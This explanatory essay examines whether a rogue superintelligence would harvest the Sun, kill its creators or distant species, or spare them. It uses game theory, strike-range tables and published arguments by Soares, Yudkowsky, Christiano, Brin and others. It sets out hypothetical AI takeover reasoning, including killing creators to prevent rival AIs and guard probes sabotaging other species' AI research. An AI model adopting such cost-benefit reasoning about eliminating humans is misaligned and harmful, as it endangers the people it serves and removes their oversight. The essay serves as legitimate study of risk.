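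In Olson's standard example, probes travel at half the speed of light and take 100 million years to make full use of the matter they reach. One expander appears every billion years per 100 cubes of space, each a billion light years on a side. With these numbers, about 88% of the universe would already be in use. Olson chose them to give convenient timescales, not because they are likely, and nobody knows the real rate. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) acknowledges two limitations of the model, which spreads matter evenly and gives all expanders of a type the same behaviour.

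A late starter ends up with far less territory if it has rivals. In the standard example, an expander that starts today gets about 0.3 cubic billion light years on average, compared with about 2,400 if it had no competition. The earliest expanders get hundreds of times more than the latecomer. Olson's 2017 paper finds that if better technology raises the maximum expansion speed for both sides, a young civilisation that can already see a distant rival can end up with less territory, because the rival has had longer to use that speed.

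But only a very long delay does this damage. If an AI expanding at half the speed of light starts one year later, its eventual border with an equally fast rival moves towards it by only about a quarter of a light year along the line between their home stars.

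## Is a small inhabited world worth taking?

An AI that could harvest any star within reach would still have to decide which ones were worth the effort. Several scientists expect it to pass by worlds with life.

### Reasons to pass us by

Shostak, who works at the SETI Institute, set out the best-known version in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2010. According to a news report on the article, *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (2010), he argues that a species will probably build thinking machines within a few hundred years of inventing radio, so astronomers are more likely to find machines than living creatures. In his remarks on Centauri Dreams, he expects machines to look for matter and energy near a hot young star or in the core of the galaxy, because they don't need liquid water or air.

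The physics gives him some support. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting at MIT about machine minds that might live around supermassive black holes, which have a million to a billion times the mass of the Sun. Gas falling into an active one can shine as brightly as 26 billion Suns, and sometimes a thousand times brighter still. Energy in one place is also more useful to a single mind than energy scattered among many stars, because a signal takes about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star but more than four years to travel from the Sun to the next star.

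The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects AIs to leave. According to Axios (2017), he predicts that they will see little point in staying in "our bit of the biosphere" and will colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years. In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, comes to a similar view after estimating how common such AIs are. The estimate uses the Drake equation,

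$$N = R^*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_l\, f_i\, f_c\, L$$

where $N$ is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. $R^*$ is the number of stars that form each year, and $L$ is how long a civilisation lasts. The factors in between cover the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star, and the chances of life, intelligence and detectable technology. Most of these are very uncertain, so De Visscher drew each one at random from a wide range, 100,000 times over, for both biological species and AIs. The AIs faced an extra hurdle, since a species has to build them first, but they lasted longer, with a median of a million years compared with a thousand.

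The Milky Way contained a detectable AI in 48% of the draws, only biological civilisations in 16%, and neither in 36%. The visible universe contained AIs in more than 99% of draws. These figures depend on life starting fairly easily. When De Visscher made life far less likely to start, about 95% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

De Visscher then argues that an AI would probably consider an unrelated species neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. Biological species would be too rare to compete with it seriously. The simulation doesn't support this argument, because none of its inputs concern how an AI behaves, and De Visscher calls this part of the paper speculative. The AI in the paper also sends out missions to gather physical resources, so it could still want something near a species that can't compete with it.

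The sizes involved do make it easy to believe that nobody would bother with Earth. Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

$$\frac{\pi R_{\text{Earth}}^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun has the mass of 333,000 Earths, according to NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*, so Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system. The Sun itself is one of about 100 billion stars in the galaxy, by the estimate in the University of Arizona's *How Many Stars Are in The Milky Way?* (2025), or as many as 400 billion, by one that a European Space Agency scientist gives in *How many stars are in the Milky Way?*

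### Rich stars and poor ones

Seneca Effect's *The Limits to AIs* compares the boundary between people and AIs to the treeline on a mountain. Trees and grass both live on sunlight, but above a certain height trees can't grow, so the grass gets all the light. There might be an "AI treeline" too, beyond which AIs would have no reason to expand.

But trees don't stop at the treeline because the valley is richer. They stop where conditions no longer let them grow, and they will cover poor slopes below it even when there is better soil farther down. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, applies the reasoning of his paper with Benson-Tilsen to the Sun and Earth's living things: the AI "can just harvest both". If $g$ is what the AI gains from a world and $k$ is everything it gives up to take it, the AI does better to take it whenever

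$$g > k$$

This condition doesn't include the size of the rest of the universe. Richer targets can raise $k$ for a while, because a machine sent to a poor star can't also go to a rich one. But self-replicating probes would soon end the shortage of machines, so a richer star nearby may only delay the AI from taking the poorer one.

The Sun also wouldn't rank especially low as an energy source. HyperPhysics' *Sun* quotes an estimate that 95% of stars are less massive than the Sun, and lighter stars are generally dimmer. An AI that skipped the Sun because it gives off too little energy would have to skip at least 19 stars in 20. Hot young stars provide less energy than their brightness suggests, because they burn out quickly. A star as bright as 100,000 Suns lasts only about five million years, while the Sun lasts about ten billion, so the bright star gives off only about 50 times as much energy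 over its life.

The centre of our galaxy is currently a poor source of energy. Its black hole is about a billion times fainter than an active one, and only a few hundred times as bright as the Sun. Curtis and colleagues suggest that an AI could brighten a black hole by steering stars into it. They also describe a strategy called "Spread and Suppress", in which the AI takes control of other energy sources on its way to the centre. Such an AI might therefore harvest ordinary stars too.

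For an AI built on Earth, the nearest large source of matter and energy is the Sun. In Overcoming Bias' *We Colonize The Sun First*, Hanson advises asking where useful material would attract robots, rather than where people would be comfortable, and his answer is the Sun. Even Schmidhuber expects AIs to use the sunlight that now misses Earth. He notes in a talk reported by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and says of the rest, "It's not going to stay like that". An AI that collected the rest would have to take some care not to collect Earth's share too.

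### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, asks why an AI would take care to leave Earth its sunlight. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. Earth receives about the same share of the Sun's light as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. If he did send it, the reason would be that he wanted to, and his wealth would explain very little. There are also far more ways to spend $77 than Arnault could afford.

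This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to protect Earth, but it leaves out who has to act. Arnault keeps his $77 by doing nothing. He would have to act to take $77 from a stranger, and billionaires seldom do that either. So it matters whether Earth would get its light if the AI did nothing about Earth in particular.

A complete Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block Earth's sunlight unless it left a gap. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why leaving one is awkward. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they keep overtaking it. At Mercury's distance, each collector would pass between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days, and would have to fold up or turn edge-on each time to let sunlight through.

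A simple gap would also lose more light than Earth receives. The Sun is a wide disc, so for people on Earth to see all of it through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, or about one part in 73,000 of the swarm's area. On Yudkowsky's scale, the price of sparing Earth would rise from $77 to about $2.3 million, still a very small part of $170 billion. The AI could recover nearly all of the difference by placing more collectors farther out to catch the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth.

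It is less clear whether the planet would freeze. Soares expects it to, while the online companion says infrared radiation from the collectors could cook it. Earth would freeze if the AI stored the energy or beamed it far away. But if the AI used the energy where it was collected, nearly all of it would become heat, and Earth might stay warm. Even then, most plants would die because they can't live on infrared.

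A swarm outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth but send heat back inwards. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates this effect for a sphere made of solar panels. A complete sphere would heat Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial one at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C, but it would take silicon equal to about two-fifths of Mercury's mass. An AI with modest needs might build something like this and happen to leave Earth habitable, but one that always wanted more energy would have no reason to stop at 4%.

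An AI would let people keep their sunlight in exchange for their work only if it valued the work more than anything else it could do with the light. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country needs 26 hours of work to make its own hot dogs and buns, but only 25 if it trades with a less productive neighbour. Trading saves the country an hour compared with leaving the neighbour alone, but if seizing the neighbour's land would save two hours, the country would gain more by doing that.

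### On the creators' planet

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion applies to an AI that already controls the Sun's whole output, but a rogue AI would start with only the power stations and factories it took from its creators. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 billion billion joules a year. The table shows what Earth could offer to an AI with that supply and to one with a complete Dyson swarm. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. The figures for living things assume they contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon.

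| Source of energy on Earth | Value to an AI with humanity's present supply | Value to an AI with a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 times its present power | One part in 2.2 billion of its power |
| Burning every living thing | About 30 years' supply | About 50 millionths of a second's supply |
| Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans | 25 billion years' supply | About 11 hours' supply |

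Soares emphasises the energy in living things, recalling that a square metre of them would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, which is roughly right for land. An AI might want that energy in its first years, but it would be almost worthless to one with a swarm. An AI's demand for energy is therefore most dangerous to its creators near the beginning, when it has little besides their planet.

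The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable without wanting anything that people need. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of extra heat only by becoming hotter. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long energy use could grow before Earth's surface reached the boiling point of water:

$$t \approx \frac{10}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the yearly growth rate. The 10 is there because energy use would have to multiply by about 22,000, or roughly $e^{10}$. At 3% growth, boiling would take 333 years. At 15%, the recent growth rate for AI's electricity use, it would take 67 years.

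Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that even 1% annual growth in energy use would end habitable conditions within about a thousand years. More efficient machines wouldn't help much, because even if they gave off a tenth as much heat, 15% annual growth would cancel the improvement in about 15 years. Solar panels add less heat than fusion, but they still warm a planet by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

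These calculations assume that the growth happens on the planet. If the AI soon moved its industry to Mercury, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, Earth would escape the waste heat but still lose its sunlight to the swarm. Moving early might also slow the AI down. According to the online companion, Earth's oceans could cool the AI's computers and Earth's rock could become probes, so an AI that didn't use them would lose time.

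In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that killing humans would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one in a trillion. This fits Ord's geometry, in which a month's delay loses about one galaxy in 60 billion. Christiano thinks that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm, and that an AI fighting another AI might be unable to spare even a few days.

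With so little at stake, even a very weak wish to keep people alive could be enough for an AI to spare them. An AI with no such wish would still be slightly better off taking the last trillionth of the resources. Soares adds that it would have a separate reason to kill its creators, who might build a rival.

### At a distant star

A distant species has an advantage over the AI's creators, because its sunlight will keep arriving unless the AI sends something to stop it. But launching a small probe takes very little energy, and the AI would gain the star's whole output, which is about 2.2 billion times the light that falls on a planet like Earth. The inhabited planet's small size therefore hardly affects whether the star is worth taking.

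The AI's wealth might protect the species. If an AI already has $n$ stars, one more increases its holdings by only $1/n$. At the density of stars near the Sun, there would be about ten million star systems within 1,000 light years of the AI's home. If it had already taken all of those, one more star at that distance would add only a ten-millionth to its holdings.

A probe would still need only a trivial amount of energy, but the danger of a hostile copy of the AI might be significant. Suppose the AI values every star equally, and each new outpost has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining everything the AI already has. It would stop at about a million stars, roughly 460 light years from home, and a species 1,000 light years away would be safe. If the chance were one in a billion, the AI would keep going and take that species' star. The species' fate depends on its distance and on how well the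 AI controls its copies, and the size of its planet makes almost no difference.

An AI that is indifferent to a distant species will therefore leave it alone only if the AI doesn't want the species' star. It might not want the star because its goal is already met, because it expects copies of itself to rebel, or because distant energy is of little use to a mind whose parts have to work together. An AI that proved theorems could avoid this last problem by having the computers at each star work separately.

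In an earlier paper, *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Berezin argues that the first life to travel between stars would destroy all other life to fuel its own expansion, though probably not on purpose. Berezin compares it to a construction crew that demolishes an anthill because the crew has no incentive to protect it. The first expander could be a biological species or a rogue AI that turned every solar system into a supercomputer. Since Earth is still intact, Berezin concludes that humanity is probably first and will destroy the rest.

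Schmidhuber uses ants to argue for the opposite conclusion, and both comparisons are partly fair. Builders destroy many anthills, but ants survive as a group because they have many nests and people leave most land unbuilt. A species that lives on one planet is like a single nest, and an AI that used every star it could reach would leave no equivalent of unbuilt land in its territory.

A superintelligence surveying a solar system for metal would hardly miss a planet with cities and radio transmitters, so Berezin's suggestion that the expander wouldn't notice is hard to believe. But the argument works just as well if the expander notices and doesn't care. The claim that the first expander would *necessarily* destroy everyone else is too strong, because it could stop early or spread quietly, as Ivliev proposes. Earth's survival shows only that no such expander has harvested this solar system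 yet, and one that set out earlier could still be on its way.

Some life might survive even if the AI took its star. Creatures in an ocean beneath a planet's ice, living on heat and chemicals from the interior, wouldn't need starlight. If the AI had no use for the planet's ice and rock, it could enclose the star and they might never find out. De Visscher cites research suggesting that ice-covered planets outnumber Earth-like ones by a thousand to one, although technology is unlikely to develop under water.

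## Would it attack other species to protect itself?

An AI with no use for a species' planet or star might still kill the species as a precaution. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence could have this reason to destroy its creators, since they could build another superintelligence that might be strong enough to cause it real trouble. The AI could let them live and stop every attempt, but clever people would then be trying to get around its monitoring, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier. A promise not to compete wouldn't save them either, because the AI could believe the promise and still fear a rival AI they built, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can the AI be satisfied*.

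A distant species could also build a superintelligence one day. Whether that gives the AI a reason to attack depends on its alternatives. Measure every loss as a share of what the AI has. If the AI leaves the species alone, it runs a risk $u$ that the species' own AI will eventually ruin it. If it guards the species, it gives up resources $g$ and keeps a smaller risk $h$ that something slips past the guards. If it kills the species, it gives up resources $k$ and runs a risk $e$ that survivors or onlookers hit back. An AI that cares only about its safety and its resources picks the option with the smallest of

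$$u,\qquad g+h,\qquad k+e$$

For the AI's creators, $u$ is large from the first day, and the AI can kill them easily because its machines already surround them. For a species around another star, $u$ may be tiny for millions of years, and the AI may not know the species exists.

### Deadly probes

The idea of machines that roam the galaxy killing other species is older than the current worry about AI. In stories that Fred Saberhagen began publishing in the 1960s, "berserkers" are self-copying weapons left over from a war between two alien races, and they go on trying to destroy all life. The astronomer David Brin took the idea seriously in a 1983 review of explanations for why we have found no signs of alien civilisations, calling the machines "deadly probes". Brin noted that a single release of them could keep a whole galaxy quiet, because each new species would die soon after it discovered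 radio. In *Xenology*, Brin imagines a civilisation releasing them by accident.

A rogue AI could be an accident of this kind. A weapons system instructed to eliminate threats might keep doing so long after its makers were dead, even if it had no goal of protecting itself.

In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin argues that probes that destroy all life are very unlikely, because oxygen in the atmosphere has made life on Earth detectable for more than a billion years and life has survived. But an AI acting to protect itself would have no need to kill species without technology. It could wait until a species discovered radio or began research on AI, and life's long survival on Earth is little evidence against probes that wait.

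Korhonen (2013) compares interstellar war with the Cold War in *MAD with aliens*, and calls it a deeply flawed strategy for a hostile civilisation to let its victims develop technology before attacking. This is a good objection to waiting if the AI's aim is to kill. It is weaker if the AI would rather spare species that might never become dangerous, either because attacks are risky or because it learns something by watching them.

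### The dark forest as a game

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters. The argument depends on survival being every civilisation's primary need, and on civilisations continuing to grow while the amount of matter stays the same. It also depends on two claims about the distances between stars: civilisations that far apart can never be sure of each other's intentions, and a weak one may overtake a strong one in less time than it takes them to exchange messages. On these assumptions, the safest policy is to stay hidden and destroy any civilisation you find.

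*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) links both hiding and deadly probes to the lack of warning before a fast attack. In its example, a vessel flies for a year at so close to the speed of light that it arrives only 0.15 seconds after its own signals.

A simple game shows how much the argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose an AI and another power have located each other. Each either waits or strikes without learning the other's choice in time to react. The AI's payoff is listed first in each pair.

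| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **The AI strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Destruction scores 0. A successful strike scores 8 instead of 10 because it uses resources and may reveal where the attacker is. If both strike, each has an even chance of surviving, which is worth 4. Whether both are waiting or both are striking, neither gains by being the only one to switch.

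If the AI thinks its neighbour will strike with probability $p$, striking is worth $8-4p$ and waiting is worth $10-10p$. Striking is better whenever $p$ is above one third, so the AI may attack a neighbour it thinks is probably peaceful. In 2018, Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis drew a similar lesson from a Cold War game, as Dam (2026) recounts in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, but they added that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first.

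The dark forest argument goes further, to the conclusion that an AI should strike however small $p$ is. That conclusion holds only if striking has no downside of its own. If a successful strike scored the full 10, and both sides striking scored 5, then striking would be worth $10-5p$ and would beat waiting for any $p$ above zero. With the original payoffs, an AI that put the chance of attack at 10% would do better to wait.

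A species that has just discovered radio can't strike anyone yet, so in its case $p$ is the chance that it will become dangerous before the AI can respond. That chance depends on how far away the AI's nearest machines are.

### Can a strike arrive in time?

Suppose the AI learns about a species from its first radio signal and wants to destroy it before it builds a superintelligence. If the AI's nearest base is $d$ light years away, the signal takes $d$ years to get there. A strike at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light takes another $d/v$ years to come back, so it lands

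$$d\left(1+\frac{1}{v}\right)$$

years after the species sent the signal. If the species takes $T$ years to get from radio to superintelligence, the strike is in time only when

$$d \le \frac{T}{1+1/v}$$

A $T$ of 150 years would fit humanity if it built a superintelligence by the middle of this century. The table's last column assumes that stars are about as common as they are near the Sun.

| Speed of strike (share of light speed) | Farthest useful base if $T$ is 150 years | Farthest useful base if $T$ is 300 years | Star systems within range of one base if $T$ is 150 years |
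|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 light years | 3 light years | None |
| 10% | 14 light years | 27 light years | About 25 |
| 50% | 50 light years | 100 light years | About 1,250 |
| 99% | 75 light years | 149 light years | About 4,200 |

Faster weapons don't solve the problem, because the AI can't launch a strike until the other species' first broadcast reaches it. Even a strike at the speed of light would have to start within 75 light years to arrive before that species builds a superintelligence. At half the speed of light, a central base could strike in time at only one in 8,000 of the roughly ten million star systems within 1,000 light years. A strike at that speed on a species 1,000 light years away would land 3,000 years after the first broadcast, when the rival superintelligence would be 2,850 years old.

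The deadline is approximate. A superintelligence that controls only one planet is still fairly weak, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan it takes 31 years just to dismantle Mercury. If a strike could still succeed 50 years late, the range at half the speed of light would grow from 50 to 67 light years. But the AI might miss the first signals. If it missed the first 80 years of them, the range would shrink to 23 light years.

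According to Korhonen, the same delay could give victims time to establish colonies in space and build weapons of their own. Even if the galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the signal that prompted it. Korhonen estimates that aliens would need forces ready within about 100 light years of Earth to attack humanity this century after picking up its radio leakage.

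An AI could get more time by reacting to earlier signs. On Earth, farming began roughly 10,000 years before today's computers. With that much warning, a strike travelling at half the speed of light could arrive in time from 3,300 light years away. Reacting to oxygen in a planet's atmosphere would give a strike enough time to cross the galaxy. But the earlier the sign, the more often the AI would attack worlds that were never going to produce a rival. An AI with that much time could also send a machine to watch the planet and decide later.

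### Guards placed in advance

To stop young species reliably, the AI would therefore need machines near them before they sent out any detectable signal. This makes self-protection a reason to expand, even for an AI that has everything else it wants at home.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates of up to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, and the AI would have time even if it took that long. It also wouldn't have to occupy every star. If the galaxy is a disc 100,000 light years wide and 1,000 thick, the AI would need at least 15 million bases, or about one for every 7,000 stars, to keep every star within 50 light years of a base.

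Any guard able to recognise AI research and overpower a civilisation could also become a rival to the AI, for the same reasons as any other distant copy of it. The rarer technological species are, the harder this risk is to justify. Suppose one star in a billion would ever produce a dangerous superintelligence. A base watching 7,000 stars would then have about a one-in-150,000 chance of preventing one. If the base were more likely than that to turn hostile, and would do as much harm as the superintelligence, the AI would be safer without it.

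Guards would also have to last an extremely long time. Peacock (2018) argues in *Fermi and Lotka* that the number of probes that survive $n$ serious threats falls as a power of $n$. If that power is 2, only a hundredth as many probes survive ten threats as survive one. Peacock takes the rule from statistics on how many papers scientists publish and how many tournaments golfers win, so it is at best a rough guess about machines. Guards that built their own replacements could keep watch even if no single probe lasted.

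### Watching without killing

A guard wouldn't have to kill the species. It could watch them and interfere only when someone began to build a superintelligence. Brin mentions that an alien probe in our solar system could meddle in our computer networks, which might be enough to ruin a research project without harming anyone.

In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard people with much less than a trillionth of its resources and keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter proposes assigning several superintelligent "AI police" to each person.

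The energy required supports Christiano's view, at least for a mature AI. If each of eight billion people had ten guards, and each guard ran on 1,000 watts, the total would be 80 trillion watts. That is about four times as much power as humanity uses today, so a new rogue AI couldn't supply it, but an AI with a complete Dyson swarm would need only about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict. The creators are therefore in the most danger at the start, both from the AI's fear and from its need for energy.

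Soares could reply that killing a species once would remove a risk that guards would have to prevent for as long as the species exists. A one-in-a-billion chance each year that someone secretly builds a superintelligence adds up to about 99% over five billion years. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a small, hidden superintelligence could do to one with a billion times as much computing power. Nobody knows, but the harm could plausibly outweigh the small effort of killing the species.

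The threat from a weak species gives a powerful AI only a very slight reason to kill it. Soares may be right that killing the species would take fewer resources than guarding against it, but if each would use less than a trillionth of the AI's resources, killing would save less than a trillionth.

### Retaliation and witnesses

An attack could also make the AI less safe by provoking retaliation. Korhonen cites a 1954 case in which a study group for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. The United States held back partly for moral and political reasons, which might not matter to a rogue AI, but also because it feared retaliation.

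Korhonen's attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victims' ability to retaliate, and has no other civilisation to fear. The chance of punishment is

$$1-(P_{\text{identified}}\times P_{\text{hit}}\times P_{\text{destroyed}}\times P_{\text{no others}})$$

If the attacker is 95% sure of each of the four, the chance that it is wrong about at least one is 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is 34%. Any survivors could also recover quickly. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years. At the 1% yearly growth Korhonen assumes, it would actually take about 1,400 years, but even that is short for an AI planning to last billions of years.

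These odds fit a fight between civilisations that know little about each other. An AI whose guards had watched a species since the Stone Age could be almost certain that the first three conditions were met, and the guards could stay behind to hunt for survivors. Retaliation would also do the AI less damage. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light hits with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, or half that of the world's nuclear weapons. That could devastate a species with one planet, but an AI spread across a thousand stars would lose very little.

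Korhonen thinks civilisations confined to one star system are the most likely to attack out of fear, because a single hit could destroy them. By this reasoning, a rogue AI that stayed in its home system would have the most to fear from a young species, but it would also have the fewest machines within range of one. An AI that had filled much of the galaxy could strike almost anyone but would have much less reason to.

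Other civilisations might see the attack. Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike first and found that ten of them assume a known set of players. In Dam's own model, an agent has located another and wants to survive for as many steps as possible, but someone it hasn't seen may attack it, help it, or strike the agent it has located. Let $m$ be the extra steps that striking gives if nobody unseen acts, $a$ the chance of surviving a quiet step, and $n$ the number of steps after the first. Striking is the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if it puts the chance that someone unseen acts no higher than

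$$\frac{m}{m+a(n-1)}$$

In one example, the agent faces a known aggressor that attacks at every later step and nearly always kills. With $a$ at 0.9 and two later steps, striking adds 0.72 of a step, so the limit is 44.5%. With 200 later steps, the limit falls to 3.9%, mainly because unseen agents can help as well as harm. If they never help, the limit stays at about 47%.

A young species is much less dangerous than Dam's aggressor, so an AI would gain less by striking it. If the gain were only 0.01 of a step, the limit in the two-step example would be about 1%. Above that limit, striking isn't necessarily wrong, but a sensible case for either striking or holding back needs assumptions about who else is out there. In another of Dam's examples, a strike makes the striker safer because it draws in a weak attacker and leads a stronger one to look elsewhere.

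A guard could also make an attack hard to recognise. Brin notes that a probe already in our solar system could steer an asteroid towards Earth. The collision might look natural to observers at another star.

### Older rivals

If there are other civilisations in the galaxy, many of them probably began long before the AI did. Korhonen cites an estimate that the galaxy's median rocky planet is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. An older superintelligence might hold millions of stars, and would be far more dangerous to the AI than a species that had just discovered radio. Attacking that species would alert the older power to a violent newcomer and its location. Korhonen also suggests that an advanced civilisation could imitate the signals of a weak one to trick hostile neighbours into revealing themselves.

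Every older rival was once young and easy to stop, so the AI has a good reason to watch young species. But killing them would not protect it from rivals that are already strong. To prepare for those rivals, the AI would gather more matter and energy, and it might take a species' star to do so even if it did not fear the species.

### Should humanity send messages to the stars?

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence mostly listen, but a few also want to send messages. In 1974, Frank Drake and Carl Sagan used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a simple picture, encoded in 1,679 digits, towards a star cluster so distant that Brin considers the message harmless. More recently, the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev has sent messages from a large dish in Crimea. Bailey thinks it unwise to signal our presence. Brin and several colleagues resigned from committees in the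 field because they believed that nobody should send such messages before wide international consultation.

Supporters of messaging argue that it is too late to hide, because Earth's atmosphere reveals life and our radio leakage reveals technology. Brin replies that the leakage is very faint. Even Shostak, who opposes Brin on consultation, calculated that television and radar signals from the 1980s could not be detected very far into space unless someone aimed extraordinary antennas straight at us. The former diplomat Michael Michaud adds that people who send messages want them to have consequences, so they can't also argue that the messages change nothing.

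Some supporters of messaging other civilisations believe that nobody could harm us across interstellar distances. Brin considers an invasion very unlikely, but notes that the laws of physics would allow an antimatter rocket to hit a planet at a tenth of the speed of light. Zaitsev thinks that other civilisations may be silent out of fear, and that someone has to be brave enough to speak first. Brin accepts that this is conceivable, but doesn't think it justifies putting everyone's descendants at risk.

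Korhonen gives a different reason to think that messages are fairly safe. A civilisation weak enough to fear us would also have to fear retaliation, or suspect that the message was bait. One too strong to fear us could probably find us anyway, and would gain no safety by attacking.

The timeline also weakens the rogue-AI case against messaging. If humanity is 30 years from superintelligence, a strike prompted by a message sent today and travelling at half the speed of light could arrive before then only from within 10 light years, which includes about ten star systems. If superintelligence is ten years away, the limit is 3.3 light years, closer than the nearest star. An AI with a guard in our solar system would already know about us. A message would add to the danger mainly if the AI had a base very close by that couldn't detect our leakage, or if it would attack even after we had built a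 superintelligence.

Brin demands consultation regardless of any of this, because nobody can call a message back and the whole species would share the risk. Shostak fears that consultation would lead to a permanent ban, since people might reject any risk of extinction, however small. Brin points to the Asilomar process, in which geneticists discussed the dangers of their work, agreed on safety measures and continued their research. If a public review of that kind found the risk low enough, Brin would allow the messages.

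## Would it spare a species if sparing were cheap?

One inhabited planet offers a mature AI very little material, and its people pose very little danger. In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts the gain from killing everyone at a billionth to a trillionth of an AI's resources. He argues that almost any preference the AI has about people, for or against them, should matter more than the material.

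### Preferences worth a trillionth

A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Training is also messy, and could leave an AI with many weak preferences, including some about the civilisation that built it. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little about its makers, but thinks 10% is too low.

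The argument doesn't show that people would be safe, because a weak preference *against* their survival would also outweigh the material. Christiano thinks there is about an even chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, and gives three main reasons an AI might kill humanity. The most likely is a war between powerful AIs, in which a few days' delay could decide who wins. A weak AI might also kill people during the takeover, to carry out a threat or to stop them fighting back. Or an AI might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Christiano considers each of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

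Christiano continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, with an example that puts humans in the AI's place. In it, humans are about to meet a weaker species that can talk to them and that they have no reason to kill. Before the humans arrive, some members of the species hope to be left alone with a trillionth of the universe, while others expect the humans to remake their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks ordinary people would ask the species what it wanted, and would try something else if it hated their plans.

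### Where a small motive could come from

The most direct source of an AI's consideration for us would be its training. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) suggests that learning from human writing might make AIs about as considerate towards us as we would be towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no effort. On this view, humanity would survive in comfort, but AIs would permanently keep nearly all of the universe. They would have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to treat people the way people treat farm animals.

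How the training went wrong also matters. A participant in the 2024 discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* suggests that if companies cut corners under commercial pressure, the AI may value human welfare alongside other things, but if training failed completely, it may not value human welfare at all.

Only some of these leftovers would benefit a distant species. A fondness for humans would protect only humans. But a commenter under "But why would the AI kill us?" describes a broader trait, respect for any minds that already exist. An AI with this trait wouldn't want to create people if none existed, but it would avoid trampling on those it found. The commenter says the trait would apply equally to "octopus people", so it should also apply to a species around another star.

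An AI might also spare a species because it hopes to trade with aliens. It might expect to meet other civilisations one day, and some of them might pay to have the species kept alive. Because keeping it alive takes so few resources, even a few mildly interested buyers could be enough. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record the state of people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, though most people would say that the originals had died. A distant species might attract such buyers as easily as the AI's creators would.

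### Bargains without contact

An AI might cooperate with agents it can never contact, an idea researchers call evidential cooperation in large worlds. For example, identical twins in separate rooms might each have to decide whether to give up $1 so that the other gets $10. They can't communicate, but they think so similarly that each can expect the other to make the same choice. If both give, both end up $9 better off. In a large enough universe, there may be many AIs that reason almost identically. An AI that devotes a small share of its resources to what the others value then has evidence that they are doing the same for what it values. Evolved species usually want to survive, so this cooperation could include sparing weak ones.

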